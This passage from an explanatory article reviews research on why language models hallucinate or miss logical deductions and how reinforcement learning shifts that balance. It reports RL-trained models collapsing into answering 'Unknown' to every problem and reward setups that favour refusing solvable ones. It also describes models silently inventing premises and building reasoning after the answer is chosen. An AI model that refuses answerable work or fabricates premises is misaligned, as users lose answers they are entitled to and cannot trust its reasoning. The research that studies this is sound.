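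The small differences in the table are not reliable. Vompa and Tammet trained one of these configurations (prefix mask, joint training, no r2 pairs) from three random starting points, and its accuracy averaged 91.4%, with a spread of ±4.7 points. The gap between 94.5% and 93.2% could easily come from the starting point. On deeper layered problems (depths 7 to 12), the same two models are further apart, at 84.0% and 76.2%, but these results also vary a good deal between runs.

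Across the whole table, the prefix mask raises accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons where nothing else changes, by an average of 6.0 points. The r2 pairs also raise it in seven of eight, by an average of 3.7 points. Joint training has no consistent effect on models that write traces. It helps in three of the four comparisons without feed-forward blocks and hurts in all four with them, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Joint training raised accuracy from 93.2% to 97.4% in one pair of models, but it would not necessarily produce a similar gain in others.

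The prefix mask no longer helps on average on layered problems with up to 60 propositions and depths of 7 to 12, both far outside the training range. The r2 pairs still add 5.1 points on these problems, but even the best 8-layer model in this comparison gets only about 63% right.

### The pairs also double the training data

Adding a near-copy of every problem doubles the training samples from 700,000 to 1.4 million, and the program makes new copies for each of the 15 passes through the data. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more varied training data rather than from the opposite answers.

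Vompa and Tammet checked this by halving the number of original problems before adding the copies, which kept the total number of samples the same. They ran the comparison three times with models that already had the prefix mask and joint training.

| Training data | Layered problems, depth up to 6 | Layered problems, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No r2 pairs | 91.4% ± 4.7 | 71.8% ± 5.5 |
| r2 pairs, same number of samples | 93.7% ± 1.3 | 77.9% ± 4.1 |
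| r2 pairs, twice as many samples | 96.4% ± 1.0 | 82.9% ± 3.8 |

With the same number of samples, r2 pairs raised accuracy about half as much as the full version. Their gain at depths up to 6 was 2.4 points with a spread of ±4.8, which is too uncertain to be convincing on its own. The full version's gain at depths 7 to 12 is much clearer, at 11.0 points (±3.6), but it includes the benefit of extra data.

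The evidence from direct answers is stronger. On the shallower layered problems, r2 pairs raised accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1% with the same number of samples and to 85.2% with twice as many. The extra samples made almost no difference, which suggests that the pairing itself caused the improvement. Models that answer directly may depend more on shortcuts because they have less opportunity to work through the rules.

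Nobody has repeated this check for the error balance. The charts include no model with r2 pairs and the original number of samples, so they cannot separate the effect of opposite answers from the effect of more data. Longer training on the same data is a less likely explanation for the accuracy gains. With the prefix mask, joint training and r2 pairs all in place, accuracy with written traces on the shallower layered problems was 97.4% after 15 passes, 96.0% after 30 and 96.5% after 60.

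### What more layers change

Another way to reduce errors is to give the model more layers. Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8 to 128 layers, all with the prefix mask, joint training and r2 pairs. These are their accuracies on layered problems with up to 30 propositions:

| Layers | Trace, depth up to 6 | Direct answer, depth up to 6 | Trace, depth 7 to 12 | Direct answer, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
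| 8 | 97.4% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 62.7% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 60.3% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 92.3% | 72.0% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 81.8% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 93.2% |

Adding layers improves direct answers the most, but gains on deeper problems are uneven, and the 16-layer model does worse on them than the 8-layer one. Adding attention heads, which let each layer collect several kinds of information at once, helps less. Going from 4 heads to 16 raises direct accuracy on the shallower problems from 85.7% to 90.6%, while going from 8 layers to 16 raises it to 96.6%.

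The extra layers don't necessarily need their own parameters. A model that applied one layer eight times averaged 95.9% on direct answers to the shallower problems, compared with 89.1% for a model with eight separate layers. Both models had feed-forward blocks, and the advantage mostly disappeared without them.

The number of layers a model needs also depends on how many premises each rule has. If every rule has one premise, a model that merges rules can double the length of chain it covers with each layer, so three rounds of merging are enough for a chain of six rules. Merging is much harder when rules have several premises. On random problems at depth 6, 4-layer models answered 92% correctly when all rules had one premise and 60% when all had three. With 8 layers, the figures were 95% and 81%.

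In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions that required two, three or four linked steps without writing out the steps. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. A larger model may therefore have enough layers to solve long problems but too little training data to learn how.

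Adding layers also does not remove shortcuts by itself. *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* varied the number of layers and heads in models that had to apply only modus ponens, which concludes B from "if A then B" and A. Deeper models learned faster, and the models managed two-step problems, but they struggled with longer problems and with ones unlike their training data, which the study attributes to shortcuts. In Vompa and Tammet's experiment, extra layers improved direct answers only when combined with joint training. Without it, accuracy on the shallower layered problems was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32, even though all three models had the prefix mask and r2 pairs.

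On layered problems with up to 60 propositions and depths of 7 to 12, written traces led to the right answer 60.8% of the time with 8 layers and 83.0% with 128. Vompa and Tammet do not split the gain by error type, so it is unclear whether extra layers mainly prevent hallucinated deductions or missed ones. Enough errors remain to make such a split worthwhile.

They did look inside the models that answer directly. For every token in the problem, they estimated from the model's internal numbers whether it had registered the proposition as provable. Agreement with a logic solver's answers rose as they added layers. But they report agreement as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number and so doesn't show whether a model registers too many propositions as provable or too few. A model that registers too many, with 60% precision and 90% recall, has an F1 of 72%, the same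 as one that registers too few, with 90% precision and 60% recall.

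## How reinforcement learning changes the balance

The small transformers described so far learned by imitating correct traces. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own traces, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend only on the final answer, so a model can pick up habits it would not have learned from correct traces.

Vompa and Tammet started with a supervised model that hallucinated deductions about as often as it missed them. They trained it further on random problems using two algorithms, GRPO and FlowRL. GRPO did not change the balance, while FlowRL made the model miss more deductions.

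### How the two algorithms use a reward

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model writes a group of traces, eight in these runs, and trace i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, Aᵢ, is the trace's advantage. Suppose six traces receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful trace has an advantage of 0.58 and each failed trace has an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes every token of the successful traces more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely.

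For each token, GRPO maximises

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − λ·KL

and averages this over the tokens of each trace and then over the group. Here w is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the trace. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful trace brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before, which keeps each update small. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and λ, here 0.04, sets the penalty for drifting.

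Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that maximising reward this way can concentrate a model on one successful approach at the expense of others. Their algorithm instead aims for a whole distribution, in which the probability of a trace y for a problem x is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(β·r̂)

The first factor is the trace's probability under the reference copy. The second depends on r̂, the reward normalised within the group as in GRPO, and on β, which sets how much the reward counts. Two traces with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference copy, so training should not eliminate a rare valid proof in favour of a common one.

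Turning these values into probabilities requires dividing by their total, Z(x). Nobody can add up every possible trace, so a small extra network learns to estimate Z. FlowRL then minimises the squared mismatch between the model and the target:

(log Z(x) + (1/|y|)·log π(y|x) − β·r̂ − (1/|y|)·log π_ref(y|x))²

Dividing by |y|, the length of the trace, keeps long traces from dominating. The full formula also includes a clipped weight that corrects for traces generated by a slightly older version of the model.

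Vompa and Tammet used β = 15, the value that Zhu and colleagues found best. In the example with six successes and two failures, this multiplies the odds of a correct trace over a wrong one by about 10¹⁵, before the length correction. FlowRL is therefore meant to protect variety among traces with similar rewards.

### What the reward encourages

The sparse reward in these runs is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward adds the step scores described earlier, plus 0.1 for a proven fact on the reference path and minus 0.1 for an invalid one. Vompa and Tammet applied each reward using either the log-probability of the whole trace or that log-probability divided by the trace's length, which made four settings.

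In the small theory from earlier sections, a model can miss c and d, or wrongly derive f, and still correctly answer that g is unprovable. The sparse reward can therefore reinforce either error.

The dense reward does distinguish such traces from correct ones. Suppose a possible next step is on the reference path with probability q and is otherwise invalid. Writing it adds 0.1q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1(2q − 1) to the reward on average, which is positive when q is above one half. Apart from the step's effect on the final answer, the dense reward favours neither inventing steps nor omitting them.

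GRPO can magnify these bonuses, which are small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer. Suppose seven traces for g derive all three provable facts, c, d and h, while the eighth omits h. All eight answers are right, so the first seven traces each get a reward of 1.3 and the eighth gets 1.2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth trace has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it alone had given a wrong answer.

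### What happened to the errors

GRPO roughly matched the starting model's accuracy on problems unlike those used in training. On layered problems, its errors remained about equally divided between hallucinated and missed deductions. FlowRL became less accurate as logical depth increased, and missed deductions came to dominate its errors. This happened in all four reward settings, so Vompa and Tammet attribute it to the algorithm rather than the reward. They show these results only in charts, without repeated runs, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

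They suggest that GRPO failed to help because it reinforced illogical steps in traces that ended in the right answer. The training problems may also have been too easy. A supervised model that differed only in lacking feed-forward blocks correctly answered 99.9% of random problems within the training range. At that rate, all eight traces are right on about 99.2% of problems, which makes their advantages all zero under the sparse reward. A batch of 64 problems then contains a useful comparison only about 40% of the time. Most of the model's mistakes were on layered problems, which this training did not include. This explanation is weaker for the dense reward, which leaves more to compare.

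FlowRL can still change a model that always succeeds. If all rewards in a group are equal, r̂ is zero, and at the start of training the mismatch reduces to (log Z)², which is zero only if the extra network estimates Z as exactly 1. A poor estimate could therefore disturb the model on problems it already solves. Nobody has tested whether this caused the decline.

### Did training narrow the range of reasoning paths?

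Vompa and Tammet attribute FlowRL's missed deductions to "empirical-support shrinkage", in which a model settles on fewer lines of reasoning and loses others. The term comes from *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which measured the effect question by question. A question belongs to a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability s, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so a large n reveals even rare successes.

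Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, could still solve 2,388 of the questions its starting model could solve, but it could no longer solve another 175. It solved 48 that the starting model could not. Models with such losses usually did better on a single attempt. On puzzles about counting legs, a ProRL model solved 28% at the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the ProRL model solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

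FlowRL's decline does not fit that pattern well, because its accuracy fell on ordinary attempts. Vompa and Tammet report no test with many attempts per problem, so FlowRL may have stopped producing some valid proofs altogether or only become less likely to produce them. It may also have learned to stop too early, which would cause missed deductions too.

The usual test can't settle this unless it is changed, because a provability query has only two answers and a model can guess the right one. A model that answered "provable" at random 1% of the time would have a 92% chance of getting a provable query right at least once in 256 attempts. A useful test would count the problems for which the model produces at least one trace that is valid throughout.

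The original FlowRL results also make narrowing a surprising explanation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 22.7% to 48.4%, while GRPO raised it to 38.3%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL reached 35.6% and GRPO 32.5%. GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions as nearly twice as varied as those of the next best method. In one problem about fitting boxes inside a sphere, the GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the FlowRL model assumed that two sides were equal and solved the resulting cubic equation. However, GRPO was more accurate than FlowRL on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems at both model sizes.

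Those models started with most of the problems unsolved, whereas the small logic model had little left to learn. FlowRL might broaden reasoning in the first case and damage it in the second. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a model's choices are, might not settle the question either, because a model can vary its wording more and still converge on fewer answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

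### Training on problems that always have an answer

In the logic experiments, "unprovable" was the right answer half the time, so the model earned rewards for it. Many training sets for mathematical reasoning contain only solvable problems. On those, both a refusal and a wrong guess earn nothing, but a guess is sometimes right.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They used PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network, rather than a group average, to estimate the expected reward. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

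After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. On UMWP, a set of word problems that includes unanswerable ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards. Song and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. However, the model was already answering most of the unanswerable problems before training.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. The table compares the models trained without and with these problems.

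| Model | Refusals on unanswerable UMWP problems | Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school problems) | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the models learned to refuse, and all four lost some accuracy on the competition problems. The lost accuracy could reflect wrongful abstention, the answer-level form of a missed deduction, or simply wrong answers. Song and colleagues do not report how often the models refused answerable problems, so their results can't separate the two. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, but it hardly ever refused even unanswerable mathematics problems, so refusals probably don't explain its loss.

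The reward does give a model reason to refuse some answerable problems. Let p be the probability that a problem is unanswerable and q the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns p on average, and answering earns (1 − p)q. Refusing is therefore better whenever

q < p / (1 − p)

For a model that cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, p is the share of unanswerable problems in training. If that share is 10%, the model does best to refuse any problem it has less than an 11% chance of solving. The threshold rises to 43% at a 30% share, and at a 50% share the model should always refuse. A model that can recognise missing information avoids many of these refusals on answerable problems.

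No single share of unanswerable problems was best for every model. Higher shares reduced accuracy more in most models. With half the problems unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't learn to refuse until the share reached 30%, when it refused about 90% of unanswerable problems without losing much accuracy.

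Mistakes in the training data could also teach a model to refuse solvable problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% of them correct. If a faulty edit left a problem solvable, the model was rewarded for refusing it rather than solving it.

The models also refused more often outside mathematics. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the time, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would have scored just as well.

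### Derive the conclusion or abstain

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, using problems closer to the rule problems above. They created two datasets, and about half the problems in each are unanswerable.

- **GraphLA** describes the prices of restaurant dishes, in sentences such as "A crab cake at Harvest Table costs 17 dollars" and comparisons between two dishes. Each comparison is a linear equation. The model has to follow a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find a price, or answer "Unknown" if a link in the chain is missing.
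- **GraphLI** gives if-then rules about campus life, along with statements that use "or" and "not". The model has to judge whether a conclusion follows after 15 steps of reasoning. In the unanswerable versions, the researchers removed or altered a premise or changed the conclusion.

After GRPO training, all three tested models answered "Unknown" to every GraphLA problem. They got 100% of the unanswerable problems right and 0% of the answerable ones. An evaluation that counted only unsupported answers would have given them a perfect score.

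Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to the advantage formula. Before training, the models solved at most 0.7% of the answerable problems, so five attempts at one had at most about a 3.5% chance of including a success. If all five fail and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Correct refusals are easier to produce by chance, so nearly all the useful comparisons would come from the unanswerable problems, and those comparisons favour "Unknown".

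The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, adds a correct reference solution to each group as if the model had written it. If all five of the model's attempts fail, the reference has an advantage of 2.24 and each failure has one of −0.45. The update then includes a term that raises the probability of every token in the reference, as supervised learning does. This term shrinks as the model improves, because the reference's advantage falls to 0.45 when four of the five attempts succeed and to zero when all five do.

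| Task and model | GRPO, unanswerable | GRPO, answerable | ANCHOR, unanswerable | ANCHOR, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA, Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 0% | 91.9% | 39.4% |
| GraphLA, Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 0% | 98.3% | 22.9% |
| GraphLA, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| GraphLI, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 61.3% | 79.3% | 77.4% |
| GraphLI, Qwen3-0.6B | 49.7% | 71.6% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| GraphLI, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 98.1% |

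ANCHOR raised accuracy on answerable problems in every row. The two weaker models still failed most of the answerable problems on GraphLA, though some of those failures may be wrong prices rather than abstentions.

GraphLI has only two possible answers, so its error rates are easier to interpret. For two of the models, ANCHOR reduced both unsupported conclusions and wrongful rejections. For Qwen3-1.7B, wrongful rejections fell from 27.1% to 1.9% of answerable problems, but unsupported conclusions rose from 15.9% to 26.9% of unanswerable ones. Its overall accuracy still improved from 78.3% to 86.0%, so accuracy alone would not show the increase in unsupported conclusions.

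The opposite collapse can also happen. After Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B supervised training followed by GRPO, it answered "Yes" to every GraphLI problem, accepting the unprovable conclusions along with the provable ones.

Starting with easier problems can also prevent collapse. Qwen2.5-3B reached 89.2% on unanswerable and 99.0% on answerable problems after GRPO on GraphLA problems with 5 variables and further training on the full 15-variable problems. The smallest model still answered "Unknown" every time, and Qwen2.5-3B failed when the easier problems had 8 variables. ANCHOR depends less on choosing the right difficulty, but it needs a complete correct derivation for every training problem. A program can write these derivations for artificial problems, but ordinary questions seldom come with one.

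### Asking for the missing premise

A model that lacks a premise can respond without inventing it or giving up. If a problem contains the rule "c gives d" but no way to establish c, the model cannot derive d, but it can soundly conclude that d is true if c is, or ask whether c holds. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that reward such responses.

In *Pause or Fabricate*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a sentence containing a number from mathematical word problems. They noticed that models often wrote something like "we need to know", then "let us assume", and carried on with an invented value. Their training method, GRIL, lets the model request the missing information and then solve the completed problem. The reward for a request halves with each earlier attempt. A correct solution earns more, and a request on a complete problem is penalized. Half the training problems were complete,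 so a model that always asked would often be penalized.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's detection rate for missing premises rose from 4.6% to 90.8% on altered grade-school problems, and the share it solved after receiving the missing information rose from 1.8% to 61.6%. Qiu and colleagues also ran a separate test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. They report recall, the share of incomplete problems that the model recognised, and precision, the share of the problems it flagged that were in fact incomplete. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often the model wrongly flagged a complete problem.

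| Model | Recall | Precision | False alarms on complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.9% → 86.1% | 95.1% → 96.1% | 2.2% → 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.6% → 88.6% | 96.8% → 98.1% | 2.5% → 1.7% |

Precision improved in both models. The smaller one raised more false alarms than before, but its correct alarms increased faster. The increase in false alarms was small, about 1.3 per 100 complete problems, compared with 44 more correct alarms per 100 incomplete ones.

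Accuracy on complete problems also improved, from 52.0% to 69.7% on GSM8K for the smaller model. But this gain is relative to the model before training, and ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems might have raised accuracy more. The training environment also rejected premature answers and always supplied the missing sentence on request, whereas real users may do neither.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, grade the response to a missing premise more finely:

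| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers from it | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the premise | −1.0 |

They compared this method, ACA-RL, with answer-only training and with training that rewards a plain refusal ("I don't know"). On their own benchmark of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, Qwen3-8B scored 8.7 after answer-only training, 48.7 after refusal training and 51.7 after ACA-RL. The benchmark rewards the same kinds of response as ACA-RL, with GPT-5 as the judge, so the three-point lead over refusal training may partly reflect a better fit to the scoring rules.

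On GSM8K, the same three versions scored 93.9%, 88.0% and 91.5%. Paying more for informative responses than for refusals thus seems to have preserved some of the accuracy that refusal training lost. A larger share of incomplete problems still had a price. In a smaller experiment, Tong and colleagues varied that share:

| Incomplete problems in training | Score on missing premises | GSM8K accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition problems) |
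|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Their results also complicate the hallucination tax. After answer-only training, Qwen3-8B's refusal score on UMWP rose slightly, from 72.6% to 74.1%, but its score for the full range of responses fell from 33.5 to 8.8. Whether answer-only training makes a model less cautious may therefore depend on the model and on what counts as caution. Song and colleagues, for example, counted only the exact reply "I don't know".

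Tong and colleagues checked for excessive refusal by testing ACA-RL on two broader sets of complete problems. It scored the same as answer-only training on LiveBench (59.0%) and slightly lower on SciBench (53.7% against 56.0%). A general tendency to refuse would have lowered both scores much further, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the remaining failures were needless questions or abstentions.

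## Why models invent facts and premises

Training can teach a model to ask for a missing premise, but this does not explain why models invent premises. Researchers have offered at least six explanations, backed by different kinds of evidence. Some experiments changed one thing, such as the order of the rules, and measured the effect on errors. This evidence is causal, although it may show that the order matters without showing how. Other evidence is only correlational, and some explanations still rest on argument alone.

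### Using the rules in the order listed

Chen and colleagues suggest that models tend to use rules in the order the problem lists them. When the next rule does not apply yet, a model may invent the fact the rule needs.

The small theory from earlier sections shows how this could happen. Its facts are a and b, and it lists its rules in this order: "a and b give c", "c gives d", "d and e give f", "f gives g", "b gives h". A model that works down the list derives c and then d. The third rule needs e, which the model does not have. It should skip this rule and go on to "b gives h". If it uses the third rule anyway, it has to assert e, and can then derive f and g by following the rules correctly.

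Chen and colleagues counted errors on problems that contained no irrelevant rules, and in those problems some other rule could always prove the missing premise. Adding "h gives e" to the end of the theory creates the same situation. Now e is provable, but the model reaches the rule that needs it before the rules that establish it. Moving "b gives h" and "h gives e" to the start of the theory would let the model prove e before reaching the rule that needs it. Without "h gives e", no order would help, because nothing establishes e.

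Chen and colleagues shuffled the rules within the same problems, so the changes in error rates are good evidence that rule order causes errors. PaLM 2-L, for example, invented facts in 8.5% of its proofs when the rules followed the order of the proof and in 30.0% when they were in reverse order. Their explanation of the effect is still an interpretation, because testing it directly would require checking whether each invented fact was a missing premise of the next rule on the list, which the published error counts do not show.

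The order of the rules also affects missed deductions, but differently. GPT-4-turbo wrongly declared the conclusion unprovable most often when the rules were partly shuffled, and never when they were reversed. Yet it invented facts most often with reversed rules, in 12.5% of problems. Chen and colleagues point out that a reversed list suits a reasoner that works backwards from the conclusion. This may help the model find a sequence of rules that leads to the conclusion, and so avoid declaring it unprovable, without ensuring that the model establishes every premise along the way.

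The habit of following the listed order could come from the way models process text from left to right, or from training on texts that present premises in a convenient order. When Vompa and Tammet changed the attention mask so that all parts of the problem statement could attend to one another, both errors became less common, but hallucinated deductions still outnumbered missed ones. One-way attention therefore seems to contribute to both errors without explaining why models invent more deductions than they miss. Vompa and Tammet's training traces always used the first applicable rule on the list, which could also have taught models to follow the listed order. A model that learned this habit but misjudged whether a rule applied would make the kind of error that Chen and colleagues describe.

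The same habit can cause mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 of them. All four models solved the original problem but failed when the sentence about the lost bills came near the end. In the published example, the model subtracted the 10 bills last and answered 290. Across 220 pairs of problems, reordering lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. A typical reordering would probably have a smaller effect, because Chen and colleagues used a program to search for orders that made a model fail and could base their rewritten problems on those.

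### Why stopping correctly is hard

A model only has to find one rule that seems to apply to write another deduction, but to stop correctly it has to establish that none of the remaining rules applies. Suppose a model has derived c, d and h in the original theory. It can continue with "d and e give f, so f", which has the same form as the correct steps before it. To conclude correctly that no more rules apply, it has to check both "d and e give f" and "f gives g".

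The risk of adding an unsupported fact grows with the number of inapplicable rules. If a model has 20 inapplicable rules left and mistakes each one for applicable 1% of the time, its chance of avoiding every mistake is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With 60 rules, the chance falls to 55%. A model that is very good at judging individual rules could still add unsupported facts to a large share of its traces.

So far, this explanation is only an argument. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reject a similar-sounding explanation, that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time and get stuck with openings they cannot complete truthfully. They reply that people also produce one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. But they explicitly ignore computation in this reply, and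 stopping correctly is difficult because of the amount of computation it takes to check every rule.

A bigger problem with the argument is that a model can also write "no more rules apply" without checking, so it can stop wrongly as easily as it can continue wrongly. This is roughly what happened on the deep Prolog queries, where models answered "unprovable" after writing far too little text to have worked through the proof. Incomplete checking could therefore cause either error, depending on whether the model then stops or continues.

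Chen and colleagues found that adding 5 or 10 irrelevant rules lowered the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L and increased the effect of rule order. This fits the argument, but a drop in accuracy does not show whether the models invented more facts or gave up more often. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would keep the proof the same, vary the number of rules with exactly one unmet premise, and count how often the model applies them.

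### Facts that look provable

A model may also assert a fact because it resembles facts that are usually provable, such as those with many rules leading to them. The best evidence for this is that hallucinated deductions became less common when Vompa and Tammet added r2 pairs, the near-copies with opposite answers, to the training data. This is causal evidence that the training data affects hallucination, but weaker evidence that models use this shortcut, because part of the drop may come from having more data.

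Vompa and Tammet also looked for shortcuts in a model that applies the same layer eight times, which let them read its leading answer after each pass. They tested it on problems of depth 6, which take six rounds of forward chaining. On random problems like those in its training, the model settled on an answer in fewer than six passes. On layered problems, it took at least six. Vompa and Tammet interpret the early answers as a sign of shortcuts. If they are right, some shortcuts remained even though this model had also trained on the near-copies. However, a model can also finish in fewer passes by merging rules, so an early answer does not prove that it used a shortcut.

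Shortcuts can also cause missed deductions. A proposition that only one rule concludes may look unprovable even when all of that rule's premises hold. Which error is most common depends on how the test differs from the training data. On the layered problems, a model will tend to assert too many propositions if it judges each one by whether any rule concludes it.

### Choosing an answer before reasoning

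A model might choose an answer before it writes any reasoning, then produce premises to support that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), using five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social behaviour and the order of objects.

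Cox and colleagues recorded each model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for a token, just before it began to reason. They averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers, did the same for "no" answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

They then scored new questions by how closely the activations pointed along w. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. On most tasks, the AUC was above 0.9, so the eventual answer was largely predictable before the reasoning began.

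To test whether this direction affects the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. This technique, called steering, often changed correct answers to incorrect ones. Adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w did so less often, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the changes.

GPT-5-mini then examined the reasoning behind the flipped answers. Cox and colleagues had it judge a random sample of 200 of these traces twice to see how consistent it was. Its first set of judgments was:

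| | Conclusion follows from the stated premises | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 | 40 |
| **At least one premise false** | 47 | 108 |

A false premise appeared in 155 of the 200 traces (78%), or 163 (82%) according to the second round of judgments. But only 47 traces used false premises in an argument that would have supported the answer if they had been true. In one of these, the problem stated that Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada and that Mel finished above Ada. The model was asked whether it was plausible that Ada finished first. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Mel finished above Ada" meant that Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. In the other 108 of the 155 traces, the conclusion did not follow even from the false premises, and this incoherent reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger.

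This is causal evidence that changing a model's leaning towards an answer can also change the premises it states. It does not show how often models invent premises for this reason without steering. Cox and colleagues classified only traces in which steering had flipped the answer, so there is no comparison with ordinary wrong answers. They also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, which may have changed some answers directly.

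The effect also seems weaker in logic. On the questions about the order of objects, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. For some models, written reasoning helped much more on these questions than on most others. It raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, which suggests that the model often worked out the answer as it wrote. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, steering had a negligible effect on its answers. That could mean reasoning models depend more on what they write, or that this steering method does not work well on them.

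Reasoning models can still give answers that don't match their reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports such mismatches in wrong answers, and also reports that models repeatedly return to the same flawed idea. This evidence is correlational, and something other than an early decision could cause a mismatch.

In graph colouring, some evidence suggests that models invent the premise before they reach the wrong answer. Heyman and Zylberberg found the highest error rates on graphs that an invented connection would make impossible to colour. If models had first decided that a graph was impossible and then invented a connection to justify that answer, it should not matter whether the connection would really make the graph impossible. The invented connections therefore seem to have influenced the answers, although a model could have made the same mistake internally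 before writing anything.

An early leaning towards "no" can also make a model miss a deduction. In one steered trace, the problem included two statements: a wren was to the left of a quail, and a cardinal was to the left of the wren. The model wrote that both statements were about the cardinal and the quail, never worked out that the wren was in the middle, and wrongly rejected the claim that the wren was second from the left.

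### Prior knowledge that competes with the premises

A model's training can also favour a conclusion that the problem rules out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed.

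Hu and colleagues' first test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either scientist, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. For example, the description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, except that the person did not formulate special relativity. The models could not search the web. To check whether a model knew the decisive fact, they also asked about it in two separate questions, one for each scientist.

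These are the results at each model's lower reasoning setting:

| Model | Errors with only the names given | Errors when the model had answered both separate questions correctly | Errors with both scientists' profiles given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
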